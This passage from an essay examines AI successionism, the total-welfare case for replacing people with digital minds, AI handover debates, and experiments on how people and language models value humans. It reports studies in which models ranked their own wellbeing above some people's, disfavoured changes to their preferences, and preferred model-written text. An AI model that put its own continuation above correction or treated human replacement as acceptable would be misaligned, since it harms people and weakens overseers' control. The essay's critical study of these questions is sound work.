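One objection he considers is that imperfection makes life richer. He replies that designers could give artificial minds whatever imperfections were good for them, and that it would be an odd coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount of misery. Another objection is that people could improve themselves instead of being replaced. He thinks creating artificial minds from scratch would be easier, and that even perfected humans would need food and space.

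The last objection is that people add to the world's diversity. Shiller answers that artificial minds could be far more varied, and that a few people could remain in small communities if diversity required it. With this concession, the argument no longer supports extinction and becomes one about how much the remaining people should have.

Shiller himself says that readers could treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

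### Total welfare and digital minds

Shiller doesn't commit to a particular theory of what makes one future better than another. The case for replacement is simplest on the total view in population ethics, according to which one future is better than another if it contains more total welfare, whoever enjoys it.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, explain why digital minds might produce far more welfare from the same resources. They wouldn't need farmland or houses, and copying one could take moments. They might also be capable of much greater pleasure. A few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever reproducing again, but no single meal affects its reproduction nearly as much, so evolution would tend to favor pain that is more intense than pleasure. Designers of digital minds could make the two equally intense, or leave out most of the pain.

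In one of their examples, the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of digital life for one month of human life. If both kinds of life are equally good, 10,000 units of energy, each enough for one year of human life, could produce:

| Division of energy | Years of human life | Years of digital life | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to people | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
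| All to digital minds | 0 | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 0.01% to people, the rest to digital minds | 1 | 1,199,880 | 1,199,881 |

On the total view, supporting people wastes more than 99% of the good the energy could have done. Shulman and Bostrom accept that simple utilitarianism would require people to hand over everything once digital minds existed and to "let humanity perish" when it was no longer useful. They don't recommend this.

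The digital lives wouldn't even have to be good. If a year of digital life were worth only a hundredth of a year of human life, 1.2 million digital years would still be worth 12,000 human years, more than the 10,000 for people. The total view prefers an enormous population with lives barely worth living to a smaller one with excellent lives, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion". Shulman and Bostrom point out that a designer could create minds whose only wish is for at least fourteen stars to exist. Filling the solar system with such minds would be easy, and it would be very good on a crude version of the theory that welfare means getting what you want.

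Many people take results like these as evidence against the total view. But philosophers haven't agreed on a replacement, because the main alternatives have bad implications too. For instance, if we judge futures by average welfare, it is good to prevent happy lives that are slightly below average.

The sums also don't show that one person matters less than one digital mind. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticises Shulman and Bostrom for not distinguishing two ways people could be outweighed. A single being might have much more at stake than a person, or a very large number of beings might each have as much at stake as a person. The difference in the table comes entirely from the number of beings, and a larger number doesn't lower each person's worth, just as the growth of the human population didn't.

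### The claims of people who already exist

A person who loses her food supply to a data centre is harmed, but a digital mind that is never created misses out on nothing, because it never exists. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up this view in 1973 by saying that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. On that view, we have no duty to create digital minds, and we have a duty not to create them if they would harm people who already exist.

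Applied strictly, the view also implies that nobody has a moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of people not yet born. Shulman and Bostrom think most people would reject it for that reason. A milder version gives extra weight to existing people without ignoring everyone else. Under that version, taking people's land and food would be wrong unless the benefits to others were enormous.

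The reply is weaker than it looks as a defence of humanity's future. It protects people who are alive now, but it would give nobody grounds for complaint if they all freely chose to have no children. It would also stop favouring people over digital minds once digital minds existed. If a government paid every resident an equal basic income, and digital minds qualified, those minds could copy themselves until each share was too small to feed a person. Shulman and Bostrom suggest limits on copying, and argue that human societies would accept similar limits if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine.

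### Doubts about consciousness and welfare

If value depends on experience and digital minds feel nothing, replacing people with them would destroy everything of value on Earth. Shiller calls it "a very reasonable stance" to doubt that we could ever know a machine was conscious, but he notes that this doubt leaves the moral question unanswered.

On the total view, doubt about whether digital minds are conscious isn't enough to justify keeping humanity. With 120 years of digital life for each year of human life, digital minds would have the higher expected welfare unless the chance of their being conscious was below 1 in 120, or about 0.8%. This is a good reason to distrust expected totals when a choice is irreversible. Even a convinced successionist ought to wait, because Earth should stay habitable for something like a billion years, and studying consciousness for another thousand years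 would use up about a millionth of that time.

Being good at things is also different from having a good life. Shulman and Bostrom compare minds of different sizes, from insects to superintelligences. If welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, then many tiny minds would produce the most welfare, and a superintelligence would be as wasteful as a person. If welfare grows faster, a few giant minds would produce the most. They also mention that blind people seem to be just as aware as people with perfect sight, although much of the cortex deals with vision. A great deal of ability may therefore add nothing to awareness.

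The argument from total welfare depends on how much welfare AI systems would have, not on whether they outperform people. It would apply to a digital mind that did nothing but enjoy itself, but not to a brilliant one without feelings. Companies choose AI systems for their usefulness, and the most useful design may not be the happiest one.

### Loyalty and coexistence

Some opponents of successionism accept that a theory of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. *Why I am not a successionist* instead bases its objection on a preference for one's own kind, like preferring one's family to strangers with similar traits. Bernard Williams defended this sort of human partiality, which gives people a reason to refuse to be replaced without having to claim that they are better than anything else.

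Shulman and Bostrom share Singer's worry about the parallel with racism, and add that people's loyalty might extend beyond their own species. Someone may feel closer to an AI adviser she has worked with for ten years than to a human stranger on another continent.

In practice, people may not have to choose. Shulman and Bostrom, who suggested the compromise in the last row of the table, point out that it is about 99.99% as good as the best option on the total view. They think it might also be more than 90% as good for people as having everything, because digital minds could make the world so rich.

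Whether people could live on 0.01% of society's resources depends on how rich society is. At humanity's present power use, 0.01% would be a quarter of a watt per person, far too little to keep anyone alive. But 0.01% of the Sun's whole output is about 220,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. The compromise would starve people if society adopted it too early, and would be extremely generous if AI ever captured most of the Sun's energy. People would also need a way to keep their 0.01% after digital minds had become far more powerful. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a majority of digital minds that want to keep the arrangement, though they ask whether it is fair to design someone's wishes in advance.

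Successors could also be people's own heavily altered descendants. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) recounts that the investor Peter Thiel hesitated when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive, then said yes and said he wanted people to transform their bodies and minds. Émile Torres, a philosopher and prominent critic of these ideas, thinks such plans would still end in the disappearance of our species. But *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) distinguishes them from replacement by separate AI systems, which many technologists reject because they want to become the successors themselves. Whether that counts as humanity dying out depends on how much our species can change and still be "us".

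In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that people should prevent its extinction. They accept an AI successor only if extinction is unavoidable, for example because of climate change or an incurable virus, since the AI might carry on something of that value. Leaving a successor when nobody can be saved is easy to accept, but it doesn't support replacing people who could live.

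### Why successionist ideas spread

Kulveit, who also led the work on gradual disempowerment, suggests that successionism appeals to people because it relieves cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. His explanation doesn't depend on whether successionism is true. Many AI developers know the arguments that their work could end in catastrophe, but also want to think of themselves as good people. Others are sad about becoming obsolete, or have always believed that progress is good. Seeing AI as humanity's rightful heir removes all of this discomfort, because it lets developers think of themselves as heroes and of the catastrophe as the birth of a successor.

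*The Memetics of AI Successionism* describes several arguments that make AI replacing humanity easier to accept. Some dwell on human cruelty and stupidity, which makes losing humanity seem less dreadful. Others compare loyalty to humans with racism or treat the replacement as destiny. Chatbots may spread softer versions of these arguments, because a persona that persuades users it is conscious is more likely to keep their attention.

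This account of why the idea might catch on is plausible, but Kulveit supports it with quotations, not measurements. He recognises that it also can't show that successionism is false. People who find AI frightening have just as strong a motive to believe that machines will never really think. He argues separately that successionism is wrong, partly because most people want their own children to inherit the future, and replacing them would take force or trickery.

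He also accuses successionists of switching between two claims. One is that some kind of succession might be good one day, after humanity has become much wiser and thought about it carefully. The other is that it's good to accept whichever AI happens to win a commercial race, which he says doesn't follow from the first.

### Developers who expect to hand over control

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that a developer at one of the big AI companies told her that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. He still thought such rule much better than everyone dying, which he feared most.

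Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handing control to AI. Teslo also overheard people say that it would be fine for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them, though she describes successionism as unpopular and says the majority want humanity to survive. She had been in San Francisco for three weeks, so her account is evidence that such views exist but not of how common they are.

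Handing control to AI is different from successionism, since people would survive and might live very well. The main argument for handing over control, as Forethought describes it, is that AI would make much better decisions than people on many important subjects. This claim about ability doesn't imply that people matter less.

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has denied that he or the company supports a handover, but Williams thinks Amodei's writings suggest otherwise. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) believes most AI companies have no better plan than a handover, even though they know people don't want one. He thinks every alternative is worse except not building superintelligence at all.

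### How low perceived worth could reduce safety

A government or company that values humanity's survival less has less reason to pay for it. Suppose an official is deciding how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone, and each extra unit of spending cuts the remaining risk by a fraction $k$. She stops when another unit would buy less than a unit's worth of safety, which happens when the risk has fallen to

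$$p^* = \frac{1}{k\,V\,(1 - s)}$$

Here $V$ is what she would pay to prevent certain extinction, and $s$ is the share of that value she thinks an AI successor would preserve.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each $1 billion spent cuts the remaining risk of extinction by 1%, and that $V$ is $10 trillion. An official who thinks extinction would destroy everything of value stops spending when the risk falls to 1%, while one who thinks an AI successor would preserve 90% of the value stops at 10%. If the risk starts at 20%, the first spends about $300 billion and the second about $70 billion. The second official accepts ten times as much risk, even though she doesn't want anybody to die.

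Resignation has a similar effect for a different reason. Someone who believes nothing can prevent the outcome assumes $k$ is zero, and will spend nothing however much she values humanity. Teslo's developer sounds more like this. He would have preferred people to stay in control, so convincing him that human life matters wouldn't help much. He would need a reason to think something could still be done.

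Other motives influence real decisions, since officials and executives want to stay alive and most have families. A successionist who insists on a worthy successor also has a strong reason to fund alignment research, because an AI that cared about nothing worthwhile would be as bad a successor as it would be a ruler. People who would accept any intelligent successor pose a greater danger. Nobody seems to have measured whether developers with successionist views do less to keep people safe.

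In 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for favouring humans over digital minds. According to Teslo, Musk first got into AI to oppose Page's successionism. That year he helped found OpenAI, which did much to speed up the race to build the systems he feared. But Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that in October 2026 Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main one.

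## Experiments on how people and AI models value humans

How well people protect humanity may depend partly on how much they think human beings matter. AI systems also now advise on decisions about people in hiring, health care and government. Researchers can test whether thinking about AI changes how people rate one another, and record which outcomes AI models choose when the options include human lives or human work, though no experiment can measure moral worth.

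Psychologists often report the size of an effect as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. A $d$ of 0.3 is fairly small. It means a random member of the higher-scoring group scores higher than a random member of the other group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups didn't differ.

### Traits people call essential to being human

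*The AI Effect* (Santoro and Monin, 2023) reports five studies, with 5,111 participants, on whether news about AI changes people's ideas of what makes someone human. The researchers began with a list of 20 attributes. People thought that AI shared ten of these, such as using logic and language, and that the other ten were distinctively human, such as feeling love, holding beliefs and having a sense of humour.

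About 800 people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that those who read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes higher. They didn't rate logic, language and the other shared attributes lower, although Santoro and Monin had expected them to. With about 400 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect an effect as small as $d = 0.2$, so the shift may have been small.

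Another study looked at whether participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. A separate study found that mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the effect.

These ratings concern what defines a human being, not how much human beings matter. They still bear on the worth claim, which depends on the assumption that people contribute nothing distinctive once AI can supply whatever they supply. The participants seem to have responded to AI by giving more weight to what they thought it couldn't supply.

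That response may get harder to sustain. Santoro and Monin ran the experiments in the months before ChatGPT made language models well known, and chatbots can now tell jokes and maintain a consistent personality. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they wondered whether people who use these tools every day still feel threatened by them. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a 2024 experiment by Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone in which people rated minds before and after seeing a language model's answers. Afterwards, they gave higher ratings to their own ability to think and feel, but were less inclined to see those abilities as uniquely human.

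### Machines that seem to have feelings

If people come to see machines as more like humans, they might also come to see humans as more like machines. *AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) tested this in five main studies, all registered in advance.

In one experiment, 195 people watched a video of the humanoid robot Atlas either dancing or doing parkour. Kim and McGill expected dancing to make the robot seem to have more of an inner life, and it did. Participants then rated three proposals that would make workers' lives worse: replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms, and tracking warehouse workers' every movement with a wristband. Average support was 3.04 out of 7 among people who had seen the robot dance and 2.64 among those who had seen it do parkour ($d = 0.38$). Neither group much liked the proposals, since both averages are below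 the middle of the scale.

Kim and McGill's explanation is that people mentally group machines that seem to have humanlike minds with humans. Because these machines still seem to have less of a mind than a person does, they lower people's impression of the whole group.

Kim and McGill tested whether a more impressive robot would make people seem even less human, as it should if the effect came from machines outclassing people. Half of the 451 participants read that the robot could also see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. Participants then rated people in general on statements such as that they are cold and mechanical, or lack self-restraint. Seeing the ordinary robot dance made people seem less human ($d = 0.32$), but seeing the superhuman one dance made them seem more human ($d = 0.37$ in the other direction).

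Intelligence alone didn't have the effect either. Among 651 people, reading about an AI therapist that responds to emotions made humans seem slightly less human than reading about a program that summarises surveys ($d = 0.21$). Reading about an AI that makes complex medical diagnoses made no detectable difference.

This is evidence against the idea that being outperformed is what makes people seem less human, but not strong evidence, because X-ray vision is a poor stand-in for a machine that does someone's job better than they do. None of the machines in these studies outperformed people at most tasks.

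Kim and McGill also tested whether the effect would change a real choice. They had 280 people read that AI was either very good or rather poor at understanding emotions. Participants then rated the average person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully mature human). The average rating was 78 among those who had read that AI was good with emotions and 83 among the others ($d = 0.27$). They then all read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose whether they would want a $25 gift card from Amazon or Costco if they won a prize draw. Among those who had read that AI was good with emotions, 65% chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others.

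Kim and McGill take this to mean that the first group cared less about Amazon's workers. I'm cautious about that interpretation, because an enthusiastic article about AI might also make people like a technology company more, whatever they think of its staff.

*Blurring the Boundary between Consumers and Consumption Objects* found in four studies that people who tend to see human qualities in objects also tend to deny those qualities to other people, and are more likely to support dehumanising policies. These are correlations, so they don't show that one tendency causes the other. Kim and McGill's experiments do support a causal link, but they measured its effects in the same survey session, and the effects could have faded by the next day.

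### Robots as a common rival

A robot workforce might instead bring people together by making groups with different beliefs, such as Christians and Muslims, seem more alike compared with robots. In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) tested this idea in six studies with more than 3,000 people.

In one study, 599 participants said how they would feel about immigrants, or people of another race, religion or sexual orientation, as their doctor, their boss or their child's spouse. The questionnaire also asked half of them about a humanoid robot in the same roles. That half rated the human groups 7.7 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half did. This might reflect less prejudice, but the human groups may also have looked better simply because participants were comparing them with a robot.

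Another study avoids that problem by leaving robots out of the ratings. Participants read an article saying either that robots were taking over jobs or that they were just a fad. Among the 323 who passed the attention checks, those who read that robots were taking over jobs showed slightly less prejudice, with $d$ around 0.2 on each of three measures, though one difference wasn't statistically significant.

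Jackson and colleagues also asked 729 people to act as treasurer of an imaginary community and share out bonuses averaging $100. When all the workers were human, participants gave Black workers $4.67 less than white workers on average. When some of the workers were robots, the gap was $1.29.

Across all six studies, the average reduction in prejudice was $d = 0.26$. One experiment, in which 583 people wrote about robots, an anxious moment or their breakfast, found no overall effect on prejudice, but those who wrote about robots identified with more human groups.

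Evidence from outside these experiments points the other way. Jackson and colleagues found that, across 37 countries, open prejudice had risen more in the ones that automated fastest, partly because unemployment rose there. Esade's *The invisible shift* describes a study in which people who imagined losing their job to a robot were more likely to say that immigrants should be the first to lose theirs. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* attributes such reactions to competition for jobs and a sense that the culture is changing.

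Both findings could be right. People may feel closer to each other when they think of robots as a rival group, but may see other workers as competitors when they lose a job to a robot. If AI outperformed people at most tasks, far more people would lose jobs to machines, so I give more weight to the more pessimistic evidence.

### Work that people made

In several experiments, researchers show people identical work and change only the label for who made it. Any difference in how people judge the work must then come from the label.

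*Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments in which people found art less creative and less awe-inspiring when it was labeled as AI-made, especially if they believed that only humans can be creative. They were also less likely to want to buy a poster with an AI label, according to PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*.

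Other researchers used the method at two large American art museums, where visitors looked at pictures of suffering miners, garment workers and disaster survivors. AI had generated all the pictures, but some visitors thought a person had made them. PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* reports that across five experiments with over 1,500 people, art aroused less empathy when people believed it came from AI.

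People also find messages of sympathy more supportive when they think a human, rather than an AI, wrote them. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) describes research by Rubin and colleagues that found this across nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI had written all the messages.

This preference could keep some people in paid work, including in what Korinek and Suh call "nostalgic jobs". But the size of the penalty for an AI label varies greatly between experiments, and in some of them people prefer the AI's work. Someone who slightly prefers a human portrait when both are free may also not pay $300 for it if an AI portrait costs ten cents. The preference also depends on customers knowing who made what. The museum visitors were looking at AI art, and labeling it as human art was enough to move them.

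None of these experiments found that AI's superior ability makes people think human life matters less. Kim and McGill's result comes closest, but in their studies people's view of one another fell because a machine seemed to have feelings. The drop was small and might not last. People also still preferred human work when it was no better than the AI's, which is evidence against the idea that they value people only for what people can do best.

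### How to infer a model's preferences

Researchers can ask AI models similar questions. A model's "preference" here means only a pattern in its choices, which needn't involve any feeling or wish.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of short descriptions of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options swapped, because models often favour whichever option comes first.

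They then looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would predict the choices. In their method, each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and some random variation $\sigma$, and the chance that the model picks $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the denominator is 1 and the model picks $x$ 84% of the time, $x$ has a utility one unit higher than $y$. If it picks each option half the time, their utilities are equal.

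The numbers fitted larger models' choices better. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in less than 1% of the sets of three that Mazeika and colleagues sampled, so their choices weren't random.

To compare lives, they asked about different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Here $N$ is the number of lives, $a_X$ is how strongly the model responds to that number, and $b_X$ is the utility of a single life. They could then calculate how many lives from one country have the same utility as one life from another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life.

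Some invented numbers show where a figure like that could come from. Suppose $a$ is 0.5 for both countries, and $b$ is 1.15 higher for Japan. With a denominator of 1 in the first equation, the model would save one Japanese person instead of one American 87% of the time. The number of Americans that would balance one Japanese person is the solution to

$$0.5 \ln N = 1.15, \quad \text{so} \quad N = e^{2.3} \approx 10$$

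If the model responded twice as strongly to the number of lives, $a$ would be 1. It would still choose the Japanese person 87% of the time in a one-for-one choice, but $N$ would be $e^{1.15}$, or about three. The exchange rate therefore depends both on how much the model favours one country and on how weakly it responds to the number of lives. A rate of ten to one may partly reflect a model that barely distinguishes between saving three people and saving ten, rather than an enormous bias towards one country.

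Mazeika and colleagues used the same method to compare the wellbeing of people and AI systems, measured in years of healthy life. GPT-4o's choices put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people. The researchers note that the model might deny favouring one country's people if someone asked it directly.

Some of the choices were also relevant to AI takeover. Larger models were generally less likely to favour outcomes in which an AI gained power by force, which is reassuring. They were also less likely to favour outcomes in which their own preferences had changed, which is less reassuring because people may need to correct a model's preferences.

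### How far the answers depend on the question

The prompt in *Utility Engineering* has no option for rating two lives as equal, so a model that treated them as equal would still have to answer with one letter or the other. Swapping the order of the options cancels out a habit of choosing "A", but not a weak association that favours the same outcome in either order. If a slightly more positive tone in the training data shifts most of a model's choices towards Japan, the method will record a strong preference for Japanese lives.

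*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, 2025) makes a broader criticism of research that uses survey questions to measure models' cultural values. Researchers often assume that an answer reveals something stable about the model, when it may come from the design of the test. Khan also shows that researchers can give a misleading picture by running narrow experiments and choosing which results to report.

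Wording still affects the advice recent models give. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) asked seven of them for advice on high-stakes decisions, describing the same odds in terms of either gains or losses. All seven leaned towards riskier advice when the odds were described in terms of losses. Changing the wording moved the advice into a different category in 14% of matched answers for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 57% for GPT-4o-mini. Asking the same question again changed the advice much less.

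Inferred preferences can still be meaningful despite the effect of wording. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated how much models would pay for things like a room with a view, using a method similar to Mazeika and colleagues'. The order of the options influenced the three larger models, but swapping it left the results much the same. Order influenced the smaller models so strongly that the method didn't work for them.

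A model's preferences can also depend on the identity it is given. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models strongly associated positive words with their own names. When the researchers told a model that it was a different one, it favored the name they had given it. This looks more like a tendency to favor whatever the prompt calls "you" than a fixed preference for a particular system.

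In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, Tian (2026) asked seven models that anyone can download to rate "a human" and "an AI system" from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, in English and Chinese. Across 6,784 responses in June 2026, the models rated the human about half a point higher overall. They also rated the human higher on being "intrinsically valuable", a result that held in all the main checks. Tian found almost the same pattern when retesting the models in September.

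The prompt format still made a difference. When models rated humans and AI systems in separate prompts, neither scored clearly higher on trustworthiness. When they rated both in one prompt, along with a dog, a calculator, a corporation and a professional, humans scored higher. The models were also fairly small, and their developers had trained all of them to follow instructions, which may include training in what to say about humans and AI. So a model that calls people intrinsically valuable may just be giving the answer its developers rewarded.

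Tian's results don't contradict those for GPT-4o, since the models and questions were different. But people could cite published experiments to support either the claim that AI values people more than itself or the claim that it values them less.

### Models that prefer text written by models

*AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024 preprint; published in *PNAS* in 2025) examined what AI systems choose when they shop or review work for people. The researchers took 109 products from a shopping site and 100 scientific papers, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write new product descriptions and abstracts. They then showed models the human and AI versions, without saying which was which, and asked which product to buy or which paper to include in a literature review.

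Research assistants faced the same choices, also without knowing who had written what. Unlike the models, they could say they had no preference. The table leaves out those answers, which makes the comparison fairer and raises the human figures slightly.

| Who chose | Chose GPT-4's product description | Chose GPT-4's abstract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89% | 70% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 95% | 82% |
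| Llama-3-70b | 89% | 82% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 53% | 52% |
| Research assistants | 30% | 65% |

Most models preferred AI-written product descriptions, while the research assistants preferred human-written ones. For abstracts, people also preferred GPT-4's version, so it may have written better abstracts. Laurito and colleagues likewise conclude that the models were biased against human-written product descriptions, but call the result for papers inconclusive.

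The human comparison is the weakest part of the study. Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary, and the research assistants weren't real shoppers. The models' habit of choosing the first option can't create a preference for AI writing, because every pair appeared in both orders. GPT-4 picked the first product 75% of the time, but a model that always did so would choose the AI-written text exactly 50% of the time. The habit therefore makes any preference for AI writing look smaller than it is.

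*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the data and found that models favoured text by other models but showed no detectable extra preference for their own. A shared taste for a certain style seems a better explanation than loyalty, especially as nobody told the models who had written each text. Calling this a bias against humans makes it sound as if the models were taking sides.

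People could still lose business if AI models favor AI-written text. Suppose two sellers offer the same lamp, but one writes her own description and the other uses GPT-4. The first seller would make 70% of the sales if customers chose as the research assistants did, but only 12% if they all had GPT-4 choose for them. She could win her customers back by paying for an AI to write her descriptions, which Laurito and colleagues compare to a tax on taking part in the market. They also consider a worse case, in which only AI-run businesses have access to the best models, so people can't pay to win their customers back.

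### From stated choices to behaviour

The lamp example requires no guesswork about how a model would act on a preference, because shopping agents do choose between product descriptions. It is less clear how GPT-4o would act on its exchange rates between lives, because it had no lives to trade and its answers had no consequences for it or anyone else.

Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence that the utilities carry over to other settings, though still only in models' answers to questions. They asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

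*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) provides a better test. It repeated the method with thousands of forced choices for each model, including choices about saving people of different countries and religions, and animals of different species. It found that outcomes a model ranked highly didn't reliably influence its behaviour when used as incentives.

Because of that gap, both the most alarming results and the comforting ones are weaker evidence of what a model will do. A model that ranks its own wellbeing above an American's might never harm anybody, and one that rates people as intrinsically valuable might not protect them. The evidence that models favour AI-written text is fairly good, at least for the models Laurito and colleagues tested, but the evidence on whether a model would look after people if it had power over them is very weak. A better experiment would give a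 model control of something that both people and AI systems need, such as computing time, and measure how the model shared it when it had no reason to think anyone was watching.

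## Observations where AI already outperforms people

Most of these experiments lasted minutes and put people in situations researchers had invented. For almost 30 years, chess players have lived with machines that beat them, and many mathematicians reached the same position within a few months in 2026. Other people already compete with AI for a first job, or ask it whether to leave their partners. Each group's experience covers only one field or one part of life, but it is real, and some of it is well documented.

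### Chess with and without machines

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and since about 2006 no human champion has had a realistic chance against the best programs. Chess uses Elo ratings to compare players. Someone rated $d$ points below an opponent can expect to win this share of the available points:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

Magnus Carlsen's chess rating peaked at 2882, the highest any person has reached, while the best programs are rated around 3600. The comparison is rough because the two ratings come from separate pools of players. But with a gap of 700 points, Carlsen would be expected to score fewer than two points in 100 games, or about three draws and no wins.

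Chess has stayed popular even though programs now play it much better than people do, which suggests that people value it for more than finding good moves. Chess.com, the largest chess website, reached 100 million registered members in 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Many of those accounts are idle, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* had a lot to do with the boom, so the figures don't show that strong programs made chess more popular. Programs also play championships against each other at a far higher standard than any human event, but far fewer people watch.

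Human chess tournaments ban computer help, and cheating causes scandals. In correspondence chess, where players have days to choose each move, the main international federation lets them consult programs, and almost all top-level correspondence games are now draws. For a while, people could still improve on the programs' play. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and programs, finishing ahead of grandmasters. The advantage of adding a person faded as programs improved.

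Human chess has flourished under rules that ban computer help, but people contribute very little to correspondence chess, which allows it. Most paid work is closer to correspondence chess, because a customer who wants a tax return or a bridge usually cares about the result.

### Lee Sedol and the professionals who stayed

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player in the world, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told *The New York Times* that he had stopped enjoying the game. He had learned Go as an art, and he thought people had lost much of their awe at human originality.

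Lee's retirement is the best-known case of AI damaging someone's sense of worth, but it may have had other causes. He had fallen out with South Korea's association of professional players and was past the age at which most Go champions peak. He kept playing for more than three years after the match. His case is also unusual because few people ever believe they are the best in the world at something, so few can lose that belief to AI. Ordinary club players had always known that others were better.

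Most younger professionals kept playing. Shin Jin-seo, who was 15 when Lee lost, became the world's top player after years of training with programs. Korean fans gave him a nickname that combines his surname with the Korean term for artificial intelligence.

Professional Go players also got better. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the move the program would have chosen. The smaller the human move's shortfall, the better they rated it. The quality of professional play had changed little for decades, then rose markedly after AlphaGo. Players also tried more moves that had no recorded precedent in the same situation, and after AlphaGo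 those new moves tended to be better.

One weakness is that a program set the standard, so a player who merely memorised a program's usual openings would score higher. But the programs beat everybody, so playing more like them probably does mean playing better. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore new moves. That is good for human skill, but it did not make professionals necessary, since the programs they learned the new moves from could still beat them.

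Go's popularity is harder to judge than chess's. DeepMind estimates that over 200 million people watched the match with Lee. But in 2024 Myongji University in South Korea announced that it would close its department of Go studies as interest in the game fell. Young Koreans had been drifting away from Go long before AlphaGo, so the closure is weak evidence of AI's effect on the game's popularity.

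### Mathematicians in the autumn of 2026

Mathematicians have had much less time to adjust. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carried a $1 million prize. The models showed that the equations for fluid flow can break down, at least when an outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Matt Baker had believed for at least a year that AI would bring "seismic and irreversible" change. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) recalled that some colleagues had insisted AI was overhyped. Four weeks after the announcement, OpenAI released 372 more results.

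In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, described the effect on his family. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for as long as he had known her towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. The release included a proof of the conjecture. Their nine-year-old son taunted her that a robot had solved the problem she had spent her career on.

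Moshkovitz found the proof bizarre and almost impossible to read without AI help. She suspected that a more natural proof might still exist, and she could imagine mathematics becoming "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could check and carry out. Aaronson mentions two consolations for Moshkovitz, that she had been right to believe the conjecture when many colleagues doubted it and that everyone else in the field was now in the same position.

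In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson wrote that he never again expected to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". If he proved any more, it would be for enjoyment or edification. Philosophers of achievement distinguish the value of doing something difficult well from the value of being needed to do it, and Aaronson still thinks he could have the first. He also said he no longer knew what to tell his graduate students about their careers.

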